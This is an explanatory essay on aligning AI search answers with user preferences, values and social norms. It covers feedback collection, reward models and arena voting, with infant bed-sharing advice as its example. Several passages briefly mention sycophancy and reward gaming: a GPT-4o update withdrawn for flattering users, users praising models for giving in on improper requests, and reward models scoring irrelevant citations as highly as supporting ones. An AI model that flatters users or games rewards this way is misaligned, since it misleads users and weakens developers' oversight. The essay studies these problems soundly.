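# How AI search answers are aligned with user values and social norms

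## How an AI search answer is made and what it can be aligned with

AI search is web search in which a language model writes an answer from retrieved documents, usually with citations. Perplexity, Microsoft's Copilot, and Google's AI Overviews and AI Mode all work this way. A conventional search engine returns a ranked list of links for the user to read and compare, while an AI search service does much of that work and shows the result as a few paragraphs. In his May speech *I/O 2026*, Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai (2026), said that AI Overviews, the written summaries in Google's results, reach more than 2.5 billion people a month.

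Alignment means adjusting a model so that its text fits some goal, value or intention. Ai, Dou and Zhang (2025) explain in *Improving GenIR Systems Based on User Feedback* why search engineers need it. Older search engines only returned pages that people had written, so their operators could screen out bad material beforehand with spam detection and keyword filters. A language model writes new text each time, partly at random, which makes screening in advance much harder, so developers now rely mostly on training the model further.

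That leaves open what the text should be aligned with. For example, a parent might type "can my baby sleep in our bed?" The risks include sudden infant death syndrome (SIDS), the unexplained death of a baby during sleep, and medical bodies in different countries give different advice.

### One query through the pipeline

The first decision is whether the query should get a written answer at all. According to Google's *AI features and your website*, the company designed AI Overviews to appear on queries where they add some benefit. Showing an overview for the parent's question therefore reflects a judgment that a short summary of advice on infant death does more good than harm.

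*NExT-Search* (Dai, Wang and colleagues, 2025) divides what follows into stages. The first is query decomposition, in which the system breaks the question into several narrower searches. Google calls its version "query fan-out". Its guide for website owners gives the example of someone who asks how to fix a lawn full of weeds. The model might also search for the best herbicides, ways to prevent weeds and ways to remove them without chemicals. The last search adds a concern that the user never mentioned and that only some gardeners have, and the finished answer will probably reflect it. For the parent, the sub-queries might be "bed-sharing SIDS risk", "how to share a bed safely with a baby" and "night breastfeeding in bed". If the second is missing, the later stages may have no safety tips to work with.

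The typed words give the system little basis for this choice. Aliannejadi, Gwizdka and Zamani (2024), in *Interactions with Generative Information Retrieval Systems*, use Robert Taylor's scheme from the 1960s, which distinguishes four levels of an information need: a vague unease, a need the person is aware of but can't fully express, a clearly formulated need, and the "compromised" version that the person submits, cut down to suit the system. AI search may narrow the gap between the need and the query a little, since people write more. Queries in AI Mode are about three times as long as traditional ones, according to Pichai's remarks on Alphabet's third-quarter results, reported by Kanchwala in *Google's AI Push Is Lifting Search*. Still, a parent who writes a full sentence may leave out the most important fact, such as that the baby was born six weeks early.

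The system next retrieves and ranks sources. For each sub-query, it collects candidates by matching keywords and by comparing meanings, which it represents as lists of numbers. A ranking model then orders them using signals such as matching terms, links to the page, the page's age and earlier users' clicks. AI search usually ranks passages, whereas older engines ranked whole documents. Ranking involves judgments about authority, such as whether a paediatricians' association should outrank a charity or a forum where parents describe what worked for them, and whether a reader in Leeds should see American advice. People settle part of this in advance. For example, *Control Search Rankings, Control the World* (Coghlan, Chia and colleagues, 2025) cites the 168 pages of instructions that Google gives the human assessors who evaluate its results. Website owners also affect which sources are available.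 In *New opportunities, control and insights for website owners* (June 2026), Google announced a test of a setting that lets a site withdraw from Google's AI answers.

In the third stage, a language model combines the retrieved passages into prose. This stage leaves the most room for judgment. When a query has several readings, a conventional search engine can vary the top links so that each reading gets a place. Aliannejadi and colleagues observe that a generated response is usually a single answer, so the model has to choose what to put first and leave much out. In an answer about bed-sharing, it might open with a prohibition or with the conditions that make the practice more dangerous. It might give the base rate, which Unicef UK's *Co-sleeping and SIDS* (2016) put at one baby in 3,710 in England and Wales, or omit it because it could sound complacent. The model can also blur differences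 between its sources. Ai and colleagues reproduce a case in which Flan-T5, an older language model, summarised several similar documents in identical words. Such blurring could remove the information some parents need, for example if two leaflets on infant sleep differ only in a line about premature babies.

A system could ask a question before it answers. British advice on bed-sharing, for example, depends on facts that the parent knows but the system doesn't have. Durham University's *SUDI Strand 1 Safer sleep quick reference card* tells parents not to share a bed with their baby if they have recently drunk alcohol or taken drugs that make them sleepy, if anyone in the bed smokes, or if the baby was born prematurely or very small. Aliannejadi and colleagues report that language models in 2024 could write good clarifying questions but were poor at working out when to ask one.

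Finally, the service attaches citations. A link to an organisation's page makes a sentence seem more credible, whether or not the page supports it (a separate section covers grounding, the measure of that support). Users can react to little besides the finished answer, so most of the click data once used to train search engines disappears.

### What the parent hopes, what the parent cares about, what others expect

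A preference is what a user picks or rates higher at a given moment. At three in the morning, with a baby who settles only when held, the parent probably hopes to read "yes". A tired parent may well choose an answer that opens with reassurance over one that opens with the risk of death.

A user value is what the user would endorse on reflection as important. The baby's survival surely comes first, but parents have other values too. Cambridgeshire and Peterborough Children's Health's *keeping your sleeping baby safe* mentions feeding, comfort and a close bond as reasons why parents share a bed with their baby. Rebecca Carlin, a paediatrician quoted by CBS News, adds cultural preference and the belief that the practice is safe. Unlike the other reasons, that belief is a factual claim, and a parent who learned it was wrong might drop the preference for bed-sharing while keeping the same values.

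A social norm is a shared expectation, held by a community or a whole society, about what may be said or done. Health authorities have firm expectations about what parents should be told, but they disagree with one another. The American Academy of Pediatrics (2022), the professional body of American children's doctors, "strongly discourages" bed-sharing. Carlin, who co-wrote its guidelines, said that the academy "cannot support bed-sharing under any circumstances". By contrast, the *safe sleep advice for babies* from Britain's National Health Service lists circumstances in which co-sleeping is unsafe and then gives tips for doing it more safely, such as keeping pillows and blankets away from the baby.

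This disagreement is more about what to tell people than about the facts. *The safest place*, from the British charity the Lullaby Trust, also says that a baby is safest in a separate cot or basket, but it gives advice on sharing a bed because many parents end up doing so, often without meaning to. Unicef UK goes further and argues that telling every parent never to share a bed can itself increase the danger. Babies need feeding at night, and in most homes this happens in a bed or on a sofa or armchair. The NHS warns that falling asleep with a baby on a sofa or chair substantially increases the risk of SIDS, so a parent who moves to the sofa to avoid sharing a bed has made things worse.

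So a warm "yes" would satisfy the preference but could go against the value behind it. A flat "no" would follow the American norm, but it might not help a breastfeeding mother who cares about exactly what that norm is meant to protect. Another norm may also apply if the parent belongs to a community where babies have always slept beside their mothers. Ai and colleagues say more generally that cultures, groups and individuals can differ vastly over what is appropriate, and conclude that developers need efficient ways to adapt a model.

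### How developers train and test for a target

Ai and colleagues describe alignment as two steps. Developers first obtain a reward, a number computed for each answer, and then adjust the model's parameters so that its answers receive higher rewards. Training may not preserve qualities that the reward leaves out.

The best-known source of rewards is reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. In the usual version, people see two answers to the same query and mark the better one. A second model, the reward model, learns to give each answer a score *r* that predicts these choices, commonly through the formula

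P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r_A − r_B)).

Training on many queries then shifts the language model towards answers with high scores. If raters pick the reassuring answer about bed-sharing over the cautious one 73 per cent of the time, the reward model learns to score it about one point higher, whether they chose it for its accuracy, tone or length. RLHF in this form captures the preferences of the raters, who may never have cared for a baby.

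Human ratings are slow and costly, so developers often use a model judge, a language model prompted or trained to grade outputs. The judge can score answers one at a time or compare them in pairs. Using its grades as the reward in training is called reinforcement learning from AI feedback. A developer can give the judge a written standard, for instance that an answer on infant sleep must mention smoking and alcohol. This can build in a norm that human raters might not apply unprompted.

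In offline evaluation, developers test a system on a fixed set of queries and assessors judge the results, with no live users involved. Coghlan and colleagues describe two standard measures for ranked results. Precision@10 counts the relevant documents among the first ten. Normalized discounted cumulative gain (NDCG) allows for degrees of relevance and gives less credit to results further down the list. In a common form, it divides the relevance of the result at position *i* by log₂(*i* + 1), adds up the results, and divides the total by that of the best possible ordering. A document in second place then counts for 63 per cent of what it would in first, and one in tenth place for 29 per cent. In practice "relevant" usually means "about the same topic", so an NHS page on bed-sharing and a blog post that calls it harmless could score equally well. For written answers, assessors or an AI model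 grade the text itself.

In an A/B test, the company gives randomly chosen live users different versions of the service and compares what they do, such as how often they rephrase the question or come back the next day. Because the assignment is random, the company can reasonably attribute the difference to the change in the product. But the test covers only behaviour that the service can record, which excludes what users do offline, such as where a parent puts a baby to sleep that night.

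### Four roles for a search engine

None of these techniques determines whose judgment should count. Coghlan and colleagues approach that question through medical ethics, where Emanuel and Emanuel had described several models of the doctor-patient relationship. In one, the doctor supplies facts and leaves the choice to the patient. In another, the doctor helps patients work out what they want, and in a third, the doctor steers them towards health even against their wishes. Coghlan and colleagues propose four comparable roles for a search engine, ordered by how far each intervenes between the user and the information. The roles are ideal types, and a real engine may mix them or switch between them from query to query.

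Customer Servant returns what matches the query as the user worded it and infers nothing further. The closest technology is Boolean search, which finds every document that contains the specified terms. The parent would get material for and against babies in parents' beds, but nothing about sofas, because the parent didn't ask about them. Despite its name, the role doesn't favor material that says "yes" when the parent hopes for that answer.

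A search engine that acts as a Librarian tries to infer what the user wants from their location, earlier searches or answer to a follow-up question, and then supplies it without judgment. Coghlan and colleagues think that modern engines behave this way for most queries. A parent in Leeds who had been reading about night feeds would get British advice on feeding in bed. A parent whose search history suggested enthusiasm for bed-sharing would get more material in favour of it, just as the librarian in Coghlan and colleagues' example recommends moon-landing conspiracy books to a borrower who likes them.

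Journalist adds what a person needs to understand the basics of a subject, whether or not they want it, and tries to be accurate, reasonably balanced and unprejudiced. Bing moved in this direction in 2017, when it introduced answers with several perspectives for sensitive queries such as "is hot yoga good for you?" On the parent's query, Journalist would report that a separate cot is safest, list the conditions that make bed-sharing dangerous, and mention that American and British authorities give different advice. It would also avoid treating families as negligent if sharing a bed is their custom.

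Teacher goes further, guiding the user towards what it treats as correct and demoting or removing what it treats as harmful or shallow. An editor who pins a health authority's page to the top of the results for a query is acting in this role. The parent would get guidance on safe sleep and no forum anecdotes. Whether that guidance included tips for sharing a bed would depend on whether it came from the American Academy of Pediatrics or the NHS.

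These four answers differ, but all of them can be free of factual errors. Anyone who calls an AI search answer "aligned" therefore needs to say whether it is aligned with the user's words, the user's aims, a public standard of being well informed, or some authority's view of what is good for the user and for others.

In discussing searches during the COVID-19 pandemic, Coghlan and colleagues lean toward some of these roles over others but don't choose one. Librarian seems to them to respect a person's autonomy better than Customer Servant, because people often lack the right words for what they need. Teacher seems to them a disproportionate way to prevent harm. For Journalist, they draw on John Stuart Mill's harm principle, under which society may restrict a person's liberty only to prevent substantial harm to others. The principle fits the parent's query unusually well, since the person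 at risk is not the one searching. They also object that the principle gives weaker support where the harm is small and confined, and that people who look up dubious claims don't always believe them or act on them. The first objection has some force here because SIDS is rare, but the harm is a death, and adding two sentences of warning restricts the parent's liberty very little.

They also predict that language models will push search towards Teacher. A service that writes one answer selects some information and leaves out the rest, and developers add guardrails, which are trained refusals and limits on what the model will produce. They argue from how the systems work and don't measure any service's answers. The prediction seems right about the amount of intervention, which is plainly greater than in a list of links, but it is less convincing about the direction. A model rewarded according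 to users' votes could use a Teacher's control over the page to give the parent the "yes" they hoped for.

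## Why user feedback becomes scarce when answers replace links

Before AI search, search engines learned mainly from what people did with a page of links, which was more plentiful than votes. Suppose a parent looks for bed-sharing advice on a conventional engine, passes over the first two results, opens the third and reads it for four minutes. The parent has unintentionally given the engine feedback on all three pages. The click and the length of the visit, known as dwell time, count in favour of the third page, and the skips count against the first two. If the parent had come back to the results after five seconds, the engine would probably have counted that against the third page.

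### How clicks retrain a ranking

The engine turns such traces into training examples, each pairing a query with a document and a positive or negative label. Training then adjusts the ranking model so that, for similar queries, pages like the one the parent read score higher and pages like the skipped ones score lower. Dai and colleagues describe a common industrial routine in which the company each day processes the latest logs, continues training from the previous day's parameters and puts the updated model into service. Better rankings bring in more users, whose clicks provide more examples, a cycle that engineers call the data flywheel.

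Clicks are flawed as judgments. People open the top results partly because they are at the top, and a good headline can attract clicks to a poor page. A blog post that calls bed-sharing harmless may well hold a hopeful parent's attention for longer than the NHS's page does. So clicks measured preferences at best, rather than values. Still, they came with most searches, took no effort from the user and pointed to one particular document, and AI search has lost that signal.

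### What a single answer takes away

A parent who reads an AI search answer has no results to skip. The answer still links to its sources, but Chang, Gomez and colleagues (2026) point out in *Your Mouse and Eyes Secretly Leak Your Preference* that people seldom follow these links and that it is unclear what a click would mean. The parent might open the NHS page because they found the answer useful and want more, or because they doubt the answer.

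Most people leave without giving feedback. Aliannejadi and colleagues explain that this is hard to interpret because some people leave when they have what they wanted, while others leave because they have given up on getting it. Some people also leave satisfied with a wrong answer. A falsely reassured parent closes the page just as a well-advised one does, and would probably give a thumbs-up if asked.

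Ai and colleagues are more optimistic, arguing that explicit feedback has become easier to obtain because people now tell a system in their own words what they want, often over several rounds. A request such as "I'm breastfeeding and need a safe way to do this at night" does reveal a good deal about what a parent cares about, but it comes before the answer, so the developer still doesn't learn whether the answer met the need. Users judge the answer itself mostly through thumbs-up or thumbs-down ratings and short comments, which apply to the whole text.

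### Why a thumbs-down doesn't identify the fault

A rating of the whole answer is hard to use because several stages contribute to the answer, such as query decomposition, retrieval and writing. Suppose, for illustration, that each of these three stages succeeds 90 per cent of the time, independently of the others, and that an answer is good only if all three succeed. Then 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 = 72.9 per cent of answers are good, and 27.1 per cent fail.

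If users give a thumbs-down to every failed answer and to no others, the probability that retrieval was at fault, given a thumbs-down, is 0.1 / 0.271, or about 37 per cent. The probability is the same for decomposition and for writing. (The three figures add up to more than 100 per cent because more than one stage went wrong in about one failed answer in ten.) A thumbs-down therefore raises the probability of a fault equally for all three stages, from 10 per cent to 37.

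Developers could respond by training against every stage whenever an answer fails, but they would usually penalise outputs that were fine. In 100 failed answers, about 111 of the 300 stage outputs were faulty and 189 were not. Knowing how often each stage fails would help. For example, if retrieval failed 20 per cent of the time and the other stages 5 per cent each, retrieval would be at fault in 72 per cent of failed answers. But developers need feedback to learn those rates.

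In real systems, the stages depend on each other, so a missing sub-query leaves later stages with too little material. A parent may also reject an accurate response because the answer was "no", even though no stage failed.

### How many people vote, and who they are

Nam, Salawa and Chandra (2025), in *Reading Between the Lines*, counted ratings in Cider Chat, an assistant for Google's programmers. Over nine weeks, 372 programmers sent it about 36,000 messages and rated about 200 of the replies, or 0.6 per cent, in 2 per cent of conversations. For Meta AI, a consumer chatbot, Han, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, report that about 0.1 per cent of the model's messages receive a heart-shaped "Love" reaction. Users have to press and hold a message to find the heart. They can also give a thumbs-up or thumbs-down, so the figure understates how often they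 react.

Neither product is a search service, and rates in AI search could differ. But if 0.6 per cent of answers were rated there too, 10,000 answers would bring in 60 ratings. At the failure rate in the example above, about 16 of those would be complaints, if the users who voted were typical. Each stage would be responsible for about six complaints, but the developers wouldn't know which stage had caused which complaint.

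A higher figure, 1 to 3 per cent of users, is also cited, but the evidence for it is weak. Chang and colleagues take it from *DRIFT* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2025), which took it from a 2024 source rather than measuring it. This figure also counts users, whereas the Google and Meta figures count messages.

People give far more feedback when someone asks for it. In *Advancing Clinical Genomic Analysis with a Skill-Centred Agent* (2026), eleven participants who tested an AI agent for genetic analysis submitted feedback 96 times over 111 conversations, a ratio of 86.5 per cent. So feedback is scarce partly because of how services collect it. But a search company can hardly copy a study with eleven recruits, and Chang and colleagues cite earlier research suggesting that frequent requests for ratings make users less satisfied.

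The few users who volunteer feedback may not resemble the rest. *Constraining Participation* (2024) reports a survey of 526 ChatGPT users from May 2023. Daily users were more likely than others to have used the thumbs-up or thumbs-down buttons, and people who had worked with AI tools before were more likely to have written comments, but both associations were weak. Among the 152 respondents who had written comments, social or ethical concern was the least common of the listed motives; most wanted to improve the product or report a fault. Of the 78 who had never given feedback, about a third didn't know that they could. Over three quarters of the respondents were under 35, and the researchers recruited partly through AI forums, so the percentages don't apply to users in general. Still, the order of the motives suggests that volunteered feedback is a poor source of information about social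 norms.

Companies sometimes publish the share of positive votes, which is a poor guide without knowing how many people voted and who they were. Microsoft announced that 71 per cent gave the early AI answers in Bing a thumbs-up, according to Search Engine Roundtable's *Microsoft*. *Who's in Charge?* (2026), an analysis of conversations that users of Anthropic's Claude had rated, found that 76 per cent of ratings were positive in October 2024 and 73 per cent in November. It warns that the raters selected themselves and that the conversations they rated may differ from ordinary ones.

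### Judgments hidden in the next message

Users who never click thumbs up or thumbs down may still write "that's wrong" or ask the same question again. Nam and colleagues used a language model to classify the sentiment of each message that followed a reply in Cider Chat. The model detected a positive or negative signal in about 8 per cent of all messages, more than 13 times the rate of explicit ratings. Its labels matched human readers' labels in 75 per cent of a sample.

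These signals are much more negative than thumbs. About 7 per cent of messages were negative and 1 per cent positive. In a public collection of ChatGPT conversations that Wang and colleagues used, an automatic classifier found dissatisfaction in 12 per cent and satisfaction in 5 per cent. The products differ, so the numbers are only roughly comparable, but the contrast with thumbs has an obvious explanation. Users have to say what was wrong to get a better answer, but they have no need to write anything when they are content. Thumbs and messages therefore sample different moments, and neither gives the true rate of success.

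The method is limited for search because it needs a later message to analyse. A third of the conversations in Cider Chat had only one message, and the share is probably higher among people who look up one fact and leave.

Follow-up messages can also run against social norms. Liu, Zhang and Choi (2025), in *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues*, labelled every user message after the first in 109 chatbot conversations and found that more than half of the later ones contained feedback. In a larger sample, they found that users who praised the model tended to thank it for not refusing improper requests. Some of these users were trying to talk the model out of its safety rules and used praise to encourage it. A developer who trained the model to repeat whatever earned praise would reward it for giving in.

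A follow-up message is one of the few places where a user may state a value outright. Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend (2026), in *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect*, mention a user who asks for a pasta recipe and then adds that it should be vegan. They wanted feedback that would improve the answer for everyone who asked the same question, so they used a model to filter out remarks like this one, and it kept only 48 per cent of the feedback. The filter makes sense for that purpose, but it shows how a pipeline designed to improve the average answer can discard evidence of what an individual cares about.

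### NExT-Search: letting users correct each stage

Dai and colleagues want to recover the detailed feedback that clicks used to provide. Their design, NExT-Search, would let users correct each stage of the pipeline separately. They propose it in a perspective paper and report no experiment.

In one example, a user asks for help planning a trip to SIGIR 2025, an academic conference in Padua. In "user debug mode", the service first shows its sub-queries. The user deletes one about sightseeing, adds one about registration and moves the question of dates ahead of the question of flights. The service then shows the documents it found. The user removes the proceedings of an earlier conference, puts the official announcement above a news article and restricts the search to the conference's own website. Finally, the user corrects the venue and dates in the draft answer. After every correction, the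 service reruns all the later stages, so the user gets a better answer straight away.

The service then trains on the logs, using the original list of sub-queries as a negative example and the user's version as a positive one. It does the same with documents and passages of text. This would largely solve the attribution problem where users recognise the fault, because a deleted sub-query shows a fault in decomposition as directly as a skipped link once showed a fault in a document.

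Whether an edit reveals a value depends on why the user made it. One parent might add "bed-sharing with a premature baby", which includes a fact that is very important to the baby's safety. Another might delete "bed-sharing SIDS risk" because it is frightening. Both would appear in the logs as corrections. If enough parents made that deletion, training would teach the system to omit the risk even for parents who would want to know about it.

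Few people are likely to make the effort, since they rarely even click thumbs-up or thumbs-down. Dai and colleagues suggest paying them through a "feedback store". A user could package a successful debugging session as a template and sell it, or earn money based on its views, downloads or success in resolving queries. A midwife might offer a set of sub-queries on infant sleep, which would bring professional standards into the searches of parents who wouldn't have thought of many of the questions. But income from views and downloads depends on popularity, and a template that reliably reassured parents might sell better than the midwife's.

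### Simulated users

For people who want to do less, NExT-Search has a "shadow user mode", in which a language model stands in for the user. The service would build a profile from demographic details, past searches, clicks and browsing history. The profile might record that the user puts convenience before cost when booking hotels. When the user is unhappy with an answer, the model would propose changes to the sub-queries, the sources or the text, and the user would only have to confirm them. Dai and colleagues expect people to delegate more of this work as the simulation improves.

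A confirmation is still a judgment by the user, though perhaps a hasty one. Once the stand-in runs without the user's confirmation, the logs contain a model's guesses about the user, and training on them can't add anything about the user's values beyond what the profile contains. The profile consists mostly of past behaviour, so the stand-in, like the Librarian, may generate requests for more of what a parent has already read, even if the parent read it out of worry.

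Experiments by Don-Yehiya and colleagues give some idea of how much a model misses when users don't comment on its answers. The researchers had a model plant errors in answers by OpenAI's o3 to 500 difficult queries. Some errors removed a crucial detail, for example by changing an instruction to delete inactive users from a database into one to delete all users. Others swapped cause and effect, replaced a name or number, or reversed a logical condition. A model then tried to improve each faulty answer, with or without a comment about the error.

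Gemini 3 Flash repaired 96 per cent of the answers with the comment and 86 per cent without it. For Qwen3-8B, a much smaller model, the figures were 78 and 43 per cent. In another test of 1,000 cases with comments from real conversations, the larger model resolved 89 per cent of the problems with the comment and 70 per cent without it, while the smaller model resolved 53 and 26 per cent.

The results for real conversations are less certain because they depend on another model's labels for whether each problem had gone away. Those labels agreed well with human annotators' labels on the planted errors (Cohen's kappa, which measures agreement beyond chance, was 0.81) but only weakly on the real comments (0.24).

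The models in this study had no profile of the user, so a simulation that included one might do better. The gap was also fairly small for the larger model on planted errors, which a careful reader can often find in the text. It was wider in real conversations, where a complaint may depend on something that only the user knows. A parent's browsing history, for example, may not reveal that the baby was born six weeks early. Simulated users therefore look more promising for finding ordinary mistakes than for discovering what a particular person values.

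### Reading preferences from the mouse and the eyes

Chang and colleagues tried to collect a new kind of implicit feedback while people read. They paid workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks, to question language models about topics from Wikipedia. Each worker chose a topic, calibrated a webcam so that software could estimate where they were looking, and asked at least three questions. They saw either one answer or two side by side, from models such as GPT-4o Mini and Claude Sonnet 4.5. The website recorded their mouse position and estimated gaze position about ten times a second. The workers also said which answer they preferred. After removing careless participants, the researchers had 1,336 interactions from 59 people.

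They then trained models to predict which of two answers a worker had preferred. A model that used only the text was right about 55 per cent of the time, against 50 per cent for guessing. A model that also used features such as reading time and the furthest point reached was right 64 per cent of the time. That figure is probably slightly too high, because the researchers selected the 50 most useful features using all of their data, including the test data. A model that used all the features, without this selection, was right 61 per cent of the time.

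Mouse data was more informative than gaze data, mainly because people have to scroll through a long answer to read it. The difference grew when the researchers used the predicted preferences to train eight small language models. GPT-4.1 mini graded the models' answers on a scale from 1 to 10. Training improved the average grade by 0.12 points when the predictions came from the text alone and by 0.35 when they came from a model that used mouse data without gaze data. Adding gaze data reduced the gain to 0.19, perhaps because webcam estimates of gaze are noisy. In a small check on one of the eight models, human raters also preferred its answers after training with mouse and gaze data.

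These gains are modest, but at least on computers, mouse movements are abundant, as clicks once were. They could also show which part of an answer held a reader's attention, but not why. People tend to spend longer on answers they like, but a parent might also reread a sentence because it was alarming or badly written.

The study predicted which answers workers would prefer, and the researchers deliberately chose topics that the workers had heard of but didn't know well, so few of them could have noticed a subtle error. A reward built this way reflects their satisfaction with answers they couldn't check. It therefore provides little information about accuracy, which most users would surely call important.

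The method can score an answer only after someone has read it, so every new round of training needs new recordings. The workers consented, and the researchers kept no video, but they warn that their results could encourage companies to track mouse or eye movements without permission. Such records are much more intimate than a thumbs-down because they can show, for example, which sentences about infant death a parent read twice.

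### Asking better questions

A simpler remedy is to improve the feedback form behind the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons. Academic researchers and eBay studied this together in *Designing the Future of User Feedback for Generative AI* (Frik, Bernd and colleagues, 2026). They compared the feedback forms of 32 products, including ChatGPT, Bing Copilot and Google Search. They then had 24 eBay experts, including designers, engineers and lawyers, assess some of the forms against 11 criteria, such as whether users could find and understand the form. Finally, they built a prototype and watched 13 eBay buyers and sellers use it to report imagined problems, such as a biased or inaccurate response.

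Forms that listed possible complaints always included the quality of the output, such as its relevance, accuracy or tone, but only sometimes included harm, bias or offensive content. If users can't tick "biased", the company may see few reports of bias and wrongly conclude that it is rare. This matters more because votes can be used in training, as they were for the GPT-4o update that OpenAI withdrew in 2025 because it flattered users.

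The user tests also raised doubts about what a thumbs rating means. Participants disagreed about whether they were rating the text or the whole feature, and they were more confused when a response combined text with recommended products. Some who had to report a serious harm skipped the thumbs and looked for another way to report it, because they thought the thumbs were just a simple vote. Participants could also misunderstand words that seemed clear, such as "unsafe", which they took to mean mainly physical danger, although the designers also meant it to include harassment.

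Frik and colleagues recommend placing labelled thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons directly below the answer, followed by an optional list of problems and a comment box. The list should include "Offensive or biased" and "Inappropriate or harmful", and a separate menu should let users report serious problems. They also want companies to explain what happens to the feedback, since few of the forms included this information. All the evaluators worked for eBay, and all the testers were its customers. Thirteen interviews also can't show whether the new form would bring in more feedback or lead to better models.

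Of these remedies, the form is the most likely to reveal users' values, because it can include questions about them. A parent could choose "Left out important info", one of the options that participants liked, to object to a pleasant answer that failed to mention premature babies. People who use the service can also report broken norms on the form if they notice them, but a health visitor who would have objected to the answer can't report it because she never sees it.

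Another weakness is timing, since the parent may not find out what the answer left out until the baby's next check-up. In the ChatGPT interface that *Constraining Participation* examined, users couldn't change their feedback after sending it, and eBay's prototype gave users six seconds to take it back. Asking users to rate an answer again a week later would come closer to capturing their considered judgment, but the service would have to keep the conversation and contact them, which brings back some of the loss of privacy.

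## What users' votes measure and where they depart from users' values

A better form might bring in more votes, but a developer also needs to know what those votes measure. Much of the public evidence comes from arenas, websites where visitors compare two answers to the same question. On Arena, formerly called Chatbot Arena, visitors type a prompt and see answers from two randomly chosen models, which the site names only after the visitor votes. As *The Value of Personalization in Large Language Model Responses* (2026) points out, the data depend on people choosing to use the site and vote, so arena voters are self-selected, as thumbs voters are. But an arena vote is more informative than a thumbs-up because it shows which of two answers the person preferred.

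### How votes become scores

Arenas usually turn votes into rankings with the Bradley-Terry model, which Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. It gives each competitor a strength *s* and uses the formula already given for reward models, with strengths in place of scores:

P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(s_A − s_B)).

A reward model scores a single answer, whereas in an arena the strength belongs to an AI model and covers everything it writes.

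A computer finds the strengths that make the recorded votes most probable. Suppose model A wins 75 per cent of its votes against B, and B wins 60 per cent against C. Those are odds of 3 to 1 and 1.5 to 1, which correspond to gaps in strength of 1.10 and 0.41 (the natural logarithms of the odds). The gaps add up, so A should beat C with odds of 4.5 to 1, or 82 per cent of the time, even if nobody has compared them. This lets an arena rank many models when voters have compared only some of the pairs. The method assumes that all preferences fit on one scale, so if C turned out to beat A, no set of strengths could reproduce all three results.

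Many arenas convert the strengths to the Elo scale used in chess, on which a 400-point lead means ten-to-one odds of winning. *DSArena* (2026), a comparison of AI agents for data science, did this with 2,038 votes. It also penalised extreme strengths to keep a short run of wins from inflating a rating.

The formula uses only the difference between two strengths, so adding ten to every strength would change nothing. The scores therefore measure which answers people liked better, but not whether any of them were good. If a parent compares two answers about bed-sharing and neither mentions the danger of sofas, the better-written one still gets a full vote. Arena offers a "both bad" button for such cases, but the basic model doesn't include that outcome. *The Value of Personalization in Large Language Model Responses* counts a tie as half a win for each side and treats "both bad" as a separate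 outcome.

Researchers can extend the model to find out which features of an answer go with winning:

log-odds(A beats B) = s_A − s_B + β₁x₁ + β₂x₂ + …

Each *x* is the difference between the two answers in some feature, such as length, normalised to a common scale. Each coefficient β measures how strongly votes are associated with that difference. If two models are equally strong and A's answer is one unit higher on a single feature, A wins with probability 1 / (1 + e^−β), which is 50 per cent when β is zero.

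### What went with winning in Search Arena

In *Search Arena*, Miroyan, Wu and colleagues (2025) applied this method to AI search. Between 18 March and 8 May 2025, they collected 24,069 conversations and 12,652 votes on 13 models through a separate tab on the Chatbot Arena site. The models came from Perplexity, Google and OpenAI, and the 11,650 users came from 136 countries. Only 19 per cent of the prompts asked for a single fact. The rest asked for things like recommendations, analysis or a summary of several sources.

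The table shows the main coefficients, each converted into a chance of winning. One unit is a step on the researchers' normalised scale, not one word or one citation.

| Feature of the answer | Coefficient | Chance of winning when one unit ahead |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Length | 0.334 | 58% |
| Length, on factual lookups only | 0.156 | 54% |
| Number of citations | 0.209 | 55% |
| Citations that support the claim | 0.285 | 57% |
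| Citations irrelevant to the claim | 0.273 | 57% |
| Citing Wikipedia | −0.071 | 48% |

The rows on supporting and irrelevant citations are based on about 800 conversations, for which the researchers downloaded the cited pages. A language model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, split each answer into claims with their links and classified each page as supporting the claim, contradicting it or being irrelevant to it. Human experts checked some of these classifications.

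The coefficients for supporting and irrelevant citations are almost the same, which suggests that votes depend little on whether a citation supports the sentence it follows. A reward model trained on these votes could learn to score irrelevant links about as highly as supporting ones, and irrelevant links are easier to produce. Contradicting citations had no significant effect, so the data don't show that voters penalized them.

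Miroyan and colleagues stress that these results are correlations. Thorough answers tend to contain more links of every kind, so voters may have been rewarding thoroughness. The label "irrelevant" also covered some pages loosely related to the claim, which readers might reasonably have found useful. And because the researchers normalised each count, one unit of supporting citations may represent a different number of links than one unit of irrelevant citations.

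Other results from the study also suggest that votes measure much besides accuracy. The researchers gave ten of the models 500 questions from SimpleQA, a test of short factual answers. The search versions of GPT-4o mini and Gemini 2.5 Pro both answered 91 per cent correctly, but GPT-4o mini won only 29 per cent of its Search Arena comparisons, while Gemini won 67 per cent. Better accuracy on simple facts therefore doesn't explain Gemini's higher win rate. SimpleQA was too easy to separate the ten models, which all scored between 89 and 93 per cent, and it is a poor guide to accuracy in the longer answers that most users wanted.

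In one test, users' votes did reflect the substance of the answers. The researchers compared Gemini 2.5 Pro with and without search in Arena's general chat section, with inline citations switched off. Across 544 votes the two versions were about even, but users preferred the version with search for factual lookups. They couldn't have been counting links, so they must have noticed something better in the text itself.

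To check that people weren't voting at random, three experts judged 100 of the comparisons. Leaving out ties, they agreed with the user 68 per cent of the time, compared with the 50 per cent expected from guessing. With so few cases, the margin of error is at least nine points either way, but that still excludes guessing. The disagreements are harder to interpret, because the user probably knew something about the question that the experts didn't in some cases and may have overlooked a mistake in others.

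### When citations help and when they hurt

Not all users prefer answers with more citations. In *On the Role of Citations in Preference Data*, Hou, Daumé and colleagues (2026) studied 12,249 comparisons in which 102 researchers had judged answers to scientific questions. They used a Bradley-Terry-style model that controlled for the answers' length and content and for which AI models wrote them. An answer's chance of winning fell by 3.5 percentage points when it was one standard deviation ahead in the number of citations, and rose by 1.8 points when it was one standard deviation ahead in the diversity of its sources. Longer answers had no significant advantage.

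This is nearly the opposite of the Search Arena result, and expertise may be part of the reason. People who read papers for a living may see a long string of citations as clutter, and may notice when five links lead to the same source. The two studies also differ in their questions and statistical controls, so comparing them can't establish whether expertise explains the difference. Even so, a developer can't assume that a coefficient estimated from one group of voters applies to another.

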